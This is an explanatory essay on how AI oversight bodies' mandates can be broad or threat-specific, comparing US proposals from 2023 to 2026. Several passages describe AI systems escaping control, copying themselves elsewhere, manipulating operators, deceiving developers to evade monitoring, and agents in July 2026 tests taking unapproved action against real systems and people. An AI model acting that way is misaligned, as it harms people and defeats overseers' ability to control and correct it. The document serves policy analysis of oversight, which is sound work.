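# Broad and threat-specific mandates for AI oversight bodies

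## What is a mandate, and in what ways can it be broad or narrow?

An oversight body is a public organisation that monitors an activity to protect the people it might harm. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power have had such bodies for decades. The first ones for advanced artificial intelligence came in 2023, when Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute and the United States announced a small testing centre in its Department of Commerce. The European Union added an AI Office in 2024. A government that founds an oversight body has to give it a mandate, which is the set of instructions, usually in a law, that sets out its tasks, the subjects it covers and its powers.

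A mandate has four elements, and legislators can make one broad while keeping the others narrow. People who argue about whether an AI body should be "broad" often have different elements in mind.

### Technology, hazards, powers and standards

Technology scope is the set of products, activities or firms that a body may act on. It might include all software that makes predictions about people, or only frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. US bills usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives four other bases for a threshold: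 facts about the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's results on tests, and its reach once in use. A tested skill at finding software flaws would bring in models that could help a hacker, while a count of commercial users would bring in models whose failure would affect many businesses.

Hazard scope is the set of dangers a body may act on. A mandate is threat-specific if the law lists these dangers. For example, the framework that Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published in 2024 listed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. If the body cannot add to the list, the list is closed, and the body cannot act on a new danger until legislators pass a new law. Drafters can loosen a list with a residual clause, a final item such as "any other harm of similar severity". A broad mandate uses a general standard instead of a list, such as serious risk to public safety.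 Legislators can also place a hazard-neutral duty on the company, requiring it to keep its product safe without specifying the dangers.

An oversight body's powers can range from only studying a technology to inspecting it, setting standards for it, licensing it, or ordering somebody to stop. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early and much-discussed proposal, covered most of this range. It called for standards for developers, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are building, and enforcement through penalties or licences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that May. Licences protect the firms that already hold one, a known drawback that Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* compared to a moat around a castle.

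A mandate also sets the standard the body must apply, meaning how likely or how bad a danger has to be before the body may act, and how much care it can demand. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", a term that covered certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. "Reasonable care" is a standard, while the casualty and damage figures set how severe a hazard must be to count. If the drafters had kept the same hazards but required proof of imminent danger, the state could have acted far less often.

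### Wide in one way, narrow in another

These elements vary freely among older regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration deals with one technology and almost everything that can go wrong with it. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), its type certification covers the design of the aircraft and all its component parts, so it applies both to an engine that might fail and to a door that might blow open. By contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission polices one kind of harm, discrimination at work, whatever tool the employer used. By 2023 it was warning employers that AI models for hiring, monitoring and pay could break existing law. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, expressed the same principle when she said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," a statement Brookings quoted with approval.

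A body can also have a wide scope but little power to compel anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines and in commercial space flight. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or issue fines, as Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* explains. This is deliberate, because being separate from the regulators allows the investigators to criticise them.

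Most of the new AI bodies resemble the accident investigators more than the aircraft certifiers, in that they lack enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a part in governing general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Of these, 48 percent hold enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies do: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Enforcement mostly stays with older ministries and sector regulators. Assessments of a mandate therefore need to grade scope and power separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) does this with one scale for how comprehensive a body's mandate is and another for its independence and legal authority.

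The US government has changed which hazards the American testing centre covers without giving it any new powers. Under President Biden, AI companies shared details of their models with it voluntarily. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It has since been renamed again, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes that phrase and refers to voluntary agreements with developers. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the centre could study other kinds of danger, though "demonstrable" seems to exclude risks that experts think plausible but nobody has yet shown. Limited funding also narrows a mandate.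 The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Why the dangers of AI are hard to list

Unlike a lift, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses. The EU's AI Act defines it, roughly, as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The developer may know little about those products. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank that runs the same model in Frankfurt and London, where the risks differ in ways the developer probably could not have predicted. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can also arise unexpectedly in the model itself and go unnoticed until after release.

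Not everyone favours a general mandate. NVIDIA and IBM have suggested leaving AI to existing regulators, use by use, with aviation officials handling AI in aircraft and medical officials handling AI in hospitals. Brookings also argued for targeting, on the grounds that a single set of rules will be too strict for a video game and too lax for a power grid. Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) replied that regulating by use worked while each AI system did one job, but fails for models that people can misuse in many fields at once or that evade control altogether, because no existing regulator is responsible for those problems. The reply is persuasive that this gap exists, but it does not show that the body filling it needs an unlimited hazard scope, because a central regulator could still work from a list of hazards.

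Whether a mandate can rely on a list of dangers depends largely on the kind of danger. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad end. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. It can lead to loss of control, which means that a system acts outside the control of its developer or user. A drafter can list misuses by asking what bad people already want, and criminal law already has names for most of what they do, such as poisoning, theft and sabotage. Drafters have no similar list for misalignment, because nobody chose the harmful aim and the damage depends on what the system is connected to at the time.

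Existing rules offer modest support for this. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions deal with what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. The support is only modest because governments with no frontier developer at home may be writing rules for the people within their reach. The events of July 2026 illustrate the point more clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, taking action that nobody had approved against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Testers, not criminals, were running the agents, so a list of criminal purposes would have covered little of what happened.

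A drafter can put "loss of control" on the list, but what the mandate covers then depends on how the term is defined. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, applies the term only to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that broke into a company's servers and was back under control an hour later would meet the looser definition above but not this one.

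Choosing which hazards a mandate covers also means deciding whose injuries count, so people can disagree even about dangers that everyone foresees. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that it would concentrate on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told The Independent in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned" about the change. Both sides were aware of bias but disagreed about whether this body should address it. It is similarly unclear whether a phrase like "serious AI risk" covers job losses and people's growing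 reliance on AI for their decisions, both of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts among the risks of general-purpose AI.

### Attaching the rules to the firm

One proposal tries to avoid some of this by changing the technology scope. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want the law to cover the large companies that develop frontier AI, with much less weight on particular models or uses. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that there are five to ten firms at the American frontier.

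Their first objection to rules that attach to models concerns the computation threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold in Senate Bill 1047. Such models get part of their strength from the computation they do while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also unclear whether the count should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation used to make artificial training data. They object to rules that attach to uses because misalignment would generally arise in training, where the user can neither see nor fix it, and because the user may be the person the system defrauds.

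They then point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous in combination even if each is tolerable alone. In this respect, an AI firm looks more like a bank than a drug company, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a medicine does not usually become riskier after it has shipped.

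Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and banking regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms the split would be easy to notice. The second is that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to cheap models from small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to govern those models.

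The proposal leaves most of the mandate open. It does not specify the body's powers, which could stop at compulsory disclosure or go as far as the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. It does not fix the hazard scope either, so a legislature could give a body charge of six companies and a closed list of three dangers. Because the trigger is a sum of money, oversight can start before anyone has agreed on the dangers. This trigger also makes a wide hazard scope easier to accept, since those subject to it are few and rich.

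### Four tests for comparing mandates

Four tests help in choosing between a threat-specific mandate and a broad one. The first is whether the body can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed. The second is accountability, meaning whether legislators, courts and the public can tell if the body has done its job, and correct it if not. Every mandate involves delegation, in which a legislature hands decisions to an agency within set limits, and a broad one delegates more. A broad mandate may also leave more room for capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, although a narrow one doesn't guarantee protection. In November 2026 an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described a request for officials of the American testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that this could lead to altered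 or muted findings, in deference to the technology industry. The third test is enactment, or whether a bill can pass at all. In the United States this depends partly on preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. The fourth is growth over time. A narrow body may drift into work beyond what people understood its law to cover, which is called mission creep, or legislators may openly enlarge its mandate. A broad body can shrink or break up, as happened to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

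## What did US senators propose in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of US senators proposed federal oversight of advanced AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted an independent body that would license developers and guard against harms of almost every sort. Mitt Romney and three colleagues also proposed licensing, but tied it to four named threats. Neither plan became law. The plans are worth comparing because both groups were drafting for the same few companies, less than a year apart.

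### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal opened by listing harms including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and cloned voices. He said his biggest nightmare was that millions of people would lose their jobs. National security hardly came up, and near the end Blumenthal said the committee would have to deal with it another day.

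Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences when necessary. He would also require models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", and bring in independent auditors. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which abilities should require a licence, Altman suggested manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. His examples covered both misuse and loss of control.

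Altman's request was more modest than it sounded. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), proposed "licensing or registration requirements", and registration alone would not let officials stop anybody.

Montgomery at first opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses and a clear definition of which uses those were. Senator Cory Booker objected that nobody could list them all. "We don't know all of them," he told her. "We really don't." He then asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor the technology. "Oh, absolutely," Montgomery replied, adding that Congress should have the skills and resources to impose requirements on uses of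 AI and to understand emerging risks. Her answer softened her opposition to an agency, but the requirements she described still applied to uses.

Supporters of an agency also had concerns. Peter Welch said Congress would have to define its scope. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, since rules that only large companies can afford to follow would keep small competitors out. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

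### Blumenthal and Hawley's licence

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, dates the two senators' plan to 7 September 2023. The plan is an outline for a law and contains no statutory language. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This gives the body a wide technology scope, which could include quite simple software if a police force used it to identify suspects.

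To hold a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and work with other enforcers. The senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the body. The body would also run a public database of models and the harm they had caused, and report on the economic effects of AI, including on employment. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to guard against capture.

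The licence conditions require developers to manage risk without naming any particular danger, which makes this close to a hazard-neutral duty. The liability provisions are almost as open. The body and private citizens could take action against a company whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", a residual clause covering other harms that a court would recognise. The framework also asks Congress to prohibit some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference. It calls for export controls against China and Russia, a right to human review of automated decisions, and limits on generative AI for children.

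A body with this mandate could have acted on a danger that nobody had thought of in 2023. It is much harder to tell when it should have refused a licence. The outline requires a developer to have the right programmes in place, but does not say how safe a model has to be or how officials would decide that a testing programme was good enough. Two sympathetic organisations noticed this gap. One of them, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the government would need to define the harms it wanted companies to prevent before it could license them properly, and offered a database of past AI incidents as a starting point. The database would help with known problems, but relying on past incidents tends to narrow a broad mandate towards a list of known threats.

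The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) supported the licence and asked for specific criteria for deciding which models need one. The group, which lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risk, wanted the oversight body to adjust those thresholds over time. It also wanted a fast track for plainly harmless systems, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud. Developers would have to report how well their models could write malware, design bioweapons, copy themselves and deceive people, "and more". This open-ended list is a workable compromise because it gives officials a starting point without limiting them to it.

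The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "a very strong and positive step". Smith thought licences were indispensable for the most advanced models and for some high-risk uses. But he didn't want a single agency to handle everything. He argued that nobody would take drug approval away from the Food and Drug Administration just because a drug company had used AI. Even with a broad mandate, then, somebody would have had to decide which responsibilities belonged to the new body and which to existing agencies, and the framework says only that they should cooperate.

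### Romney's four threats

Romney published his framework on 16 April 2024 with fellow Republican Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and wanted it reviewed regularly.

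Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have had to report big customers to the oversight body and check who they were, especially if they were foreign. Developers would have had to notify the body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against four threats (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and protect the model from theft. They would also have needed a licence before release, and the evaluation for it "would only consider" whether the safeguards against the four threats were sufficient.

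The proposed licences came in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or a limited public. This would have given officials options between full approval and a ban. Because the tiers were based only on the four threats, a model that was highly capable of fraud could still have qualified for open release.

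The senators left open where the body would sit and gave four options. The first was a committee drawn from several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. The second was the Department of Commerce, which already housed the government's standards institute and its export control bureau. The third was the Department of Energy, because it oversees the national laboratories and is used to handling nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models pose risks that "do not fit neatly" into any existing agency. In each case the staff would include AI engineers and specialists in the four threats.

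The body would also have to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report on them to Congress. The drafters evidently expected their list to go out of date. Congress could change the law in response to a report, but until it did, the body could not refuse a licence because of a new danger.

### Why the senators kept the list short

The four senators explained their framework in a letter to the colleagues leading the Senate's work on AI, reproduced in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office. They acknowledged that legislation should consider disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, election integrity and the future of work, and said their framework would be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on those subjects. They singled out the weapons risks because these could be catastrophic,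 because officials across the defence, energy and intelligence agencies had warned of them, and because senators had been told at a hearing that the government might lack the legal authority to respond.

They also had economic and political reasons. They wanted American companies to keep their lead over foreign adversaries and did not want new rules to shut out new firms. They invited comments to arrive at "a framework that can become law", and were clearly considering whether a short list would make a bill easier to pass.

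The senators acknowledged in the letter that a determined person could already find much of the dangerous information online, which weakened their evidence. They reasonably answered that they were worried about a single tool that would put it together for somebody with no expertise. Severity doesn't fully explain their choice of hazards, because loss of control over a very capable system could also be catastrophic, and the letter never mentions it. Every danger in the letter involves a terrorist, a hostile state or some other bad actor using a powerful tool. Altman's example from the year before, a model that copies itself and escapes, would be covered only if officials chose to treat it as a cyber threat.

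### A request for a fifth item

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office, gave the public until 17 May to respond. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's existence, submitted a five-page response. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to add risks from "model autonomy", meaning harm that comes from the model's own behaviour even when the user is well-intentioned and well-informed. Its examples included a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying itself to a less secure location, and manipulating its human operators in pursuit of its own goals. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily promised to test for such risks.

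This would have lengthened the list without turning it into a broad mandate. It would also have changed the timing of oversight. A person who wants to misuse a model generally has to wait until it is available, so a check before release makes sense. But a model can misbehave on its own during training or while the developer's staff are using it, so MIRI wanted evaluations from the training stage onward. It also wanted security standards to guard against the model escaping, as well as against theft.

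MIRI admitted that such tests are hard to design. To test for misuse, evaluators ask experts which actions would be most dangerous and then check whether the model, perhaps with an amateur's help, can carry them out. A test for autonomy has to discover everything the model can do, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. MIRI argued that this difficulty was a reason to do more research before models improved further and did not justify neglecting the risk. A cautious drafter could conclude instead that a law should not make a company's product depend on a test that does not yet exist. That objection has some force against a strict pass mark but less against a duty to look for the problem and report the findings, which would have been a smaller change to the framework.

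### From framework to bill

Romney's group, now including the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024) on 19 December 2024. Much of the framework had changed by then.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four and radiological |
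| Before training | Developer notifies the body | No notice to the body |
| Before release | Body evaluates the model and grants or refuses a licence | Developer runs an official test; the office may review the results and prohibit release |
| Degrees of release | Tiered licences | No tiers |
| Location | Four options | New AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce |
| Changes to the 10^26 threshold | Regular review | Commerce Secretary sends Congress any recommended changes at least every two years |
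| Penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

The largest change is that the bill dropped the licence. A developer who needs a licence cannot release a model until an official approves it. Under the bill, the developer would run the test, send in the results and give written notice. The head of the office could then open a review, which had to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the five kinds. No clause expressly made the developer wait for the review to end, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement published by Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors promised "a presumption of approval". The phrase is not in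 the bill, but it fairly describes how the bill would have worked.

The same announcement called the evaluation a "take-home test". MIRI had written that AI companies should not grade their own homework. The bill partly addressed this concern, since the developer would complete the evaluation unsupervised but the office would grade it against a standard rubric. The office could ask for more material, but the bill did not require the kind of outside audit that MIRI wanted.

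The test would measure how much a model raised the danger above a baseline, which the bill defined as a person's ability to create one of the five threats without a frontier model. This works well for information that is already online, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds nothing to the baseline. The test works less well for a model that acts on its own, because the baseline is what a person could do.

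The drafters also limited the office more strictly to the listed risks than before. The office could not require tests for any risk outside the five. Its standards for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, could "only address" ways to reduce those risks. The definition of red-teaming does mention "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only where they relate to one of the five. The office still had to study new dangers and report on them to Congress, first within three years and then at least every two years. It could have written about a new kind of danger straight away, but it could not have made any company test for it until Congress passed another law.

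MIRI's fifth item was left out, as was its advice to let the regulator update the computation threshold quickly. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to train a model of given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later with an eighth of the threshold computation could match one trained at the threshold. The Commerce Secretary could point this out, but only Congress could change the threshold.

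The bill offset these limits with unusually clear lines of accountability. The office would have had to send Congress its rubrics and yearly figures on the number and outcomes of its reviews. A developer whose model it prohibited would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review and appealed to the Commerce Secretary. The office would have drawn staff from the energy, health and homeland security departments and from several security agencies, thereby adopting part of the CFIUS option. The bill would have authorised $50 million for this work.

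This design would have struggled with incidents like those in the July 2026 tests, in which AI agents took unapproved action against real systems and people. The bill defined deployment as giving somebody outside the developer's custody access to a model, so an incident inside the company before release would not have triggered a review. The office could have treated an agent's break-in to a server as evidence of cyber risk when the developer later gave notice of release. Deceiving or harassing a person would not clearly have fallen under any of the five headings.

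### Opposition, and the end of both plans

BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported the day after the May hearing that some people disdained the idea of a licence while some AI experts applauded it. IBM argued that the law should regulate AI according to its use and that existing agencies could enforce it, an argument that applies to both designs. At the September hearing, William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said that rules other countries did not share would be ineffective because AI methods were already public and no country controlled a chokepoint. The Romney bill would have partly addressed this problem by covering any sufficiently large model accessible to users in the United States, wherever the developer was, but it could not have stopped somebody from training and using such a model abroad.

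Dally also called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction", arguing that a program can do no harm unless somebody connects it to something harmful, and that people could keep a human in between. Later events have weakened this argument. Companies now connect agents to email, code and payment systems because customers want them to work without a human in between, and the July 2026 incidents happened while professional testers were watching.

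Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, by contrast told the September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications were "half measures" that companies turn into box-ticking. He said lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all. He wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and firm duties of loyalty and care. His criticism applies most strongly to the Blumenthal-Hawley licence, which depended heavily on whether a developer had the right programmes.

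Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, and CSET noted news reports that the framework would become a bill. His subcommittee was still holding hearings on 17 September 2024, when it heard from former OpenAI and Google staff (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). AGORA's copy of the framework, collected the next day, still lists it as proposed and not enacted. The two senators proposed a different AI bill in 2025.

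The Romney bill was introduced two weeks before the Congress ended. The official copy, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page from the American Institute of Physics' policy tracker, lists no later action. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate. He had described it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. The same group had praised the much broader Blumenthal-Hawley plan fourteen months earlier, so at least some safety advocates cared more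 about getting an overseer with real powers than about how many threats it would cover.

By then the companies were changing their positions. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for the first time in two years. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he warned against rules that would hold back American AI in its race with China. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes both Altman and Smith of Microsoft, who appeared with him, as urging a hands-off approach. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes an account in which Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

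## Which dangers would the bills of 2025 and 2026 cover?

Members of Congress kept drafting bills after the Romney bill lapsed. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a testing programme with a long list of dangers, some of them very broad. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has a short, closed list of dangers and a high casualty threshold. The same year, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote a bill based on a general standard. All three bills could apply to a model that does harm on its own, a danger the Romney bill barely covered, but they differ greatly in what officials could do about it.

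### Hawley and Blumenthal's second attempt

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which the two senators introduced on 29 September 2025, gave up the licence they had wanted two years earlier. The Department of Energy would instead spend seven years testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to find out how likely each was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers five things, as well as attempts at any of them:

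- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the US government will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do

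Some items on this list are nearly as broad as a general standard. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario in seven alternative ways. One is that the system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a chatbot that replies in French when asked for English. The last is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". None of the five items on the list has a minimum number of casualties or a minimum dollar amount.

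The senators could make the programme this broad because a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. They could not release a model until they had complied. The results would go to the developer and to Congress, and within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The Secretary would also have to draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, for use if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive.

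CSET complained in 2023 that the government needed to define the harms before it could license anyone. The 2025 bill is a sensible response, since it calls for collecting evidence first and defining the harms later. But for the time being, nobody could act on the test results.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft's main duties for large developers were to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and submit to outside audits. The draft already defined "catastrophic risk", as her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows. On 23 July the two members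 and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill on frontier models. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as part of the same broader plan. The bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

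Almost everything in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. A danger has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
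4. The harm comes from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model does something on a list of three kinds of conduct.

The list covers three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is helping somebody develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but only if the help is not publicly available. The second is carrying out a cyberattack, or doing anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. The third is escaping the control of its developer or user.

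The bill then excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

Using the names of crimes to describe misalignment is clever, because it gives drafters a ready-made list of harmful acts. But the bill omits arson and sabotage, either of which could destroy $1 billion of property. The four crimes it includes also generally depend on what the offender intended or knew, and the bill gives no guidance on how to determine this for a model.

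Two other details narrow the definition. Property includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a stock market crash set off by trading agents would not count, however large. The risk also has to be "foreseeable", which is a strange condition for a technology whose abilities have often surprised its developers. Courts in injury cases usually ask whether somebody could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact chain of events. If judges read the bill that way, the word would exclude little beyond what the list already excludes. Under a stricter reading, a developer could argue in its defense that nobody had seen the failure before.

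A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could write rules about developers' safety plans, outside assessors and reporting, but could not add a fourth kind of conduct to the list. The Romney bill had at least required its office to study new dangers and tell Congress about them. The FRONTIER Act requires reports on past incidents, emergency orders and the market for assessors, but not on dangers outside the definition.

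### Incidents, powers and thresholds

Developers would have to report a wider set of events than the definition of catastrophic risk covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. The term covers four kinds of event: somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report theft of weights and loss of control regardless of the number of casualties.

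The bill does not define loss of control, and the vagueness probably helps. A developer would be unwise not to report a brief escape, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count it as loss of control. Some of the July 2026 testing incidents would probably have been reportable if they involved a frontier developer's model. The bill exempts behaviour that testers deliberately provoke, but only in the item on deception.

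Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, soon sought to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment would deal with a different problem from incident reports, which reach the government only after something has gone wrong.

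An employee could tell the government about an incident inside a company, because the reporting channel is open to the public. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. Those protections matter most for loss of control and deception, which employees may notice months before anyone outside the company.

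Larger firms have more duties, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended. Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

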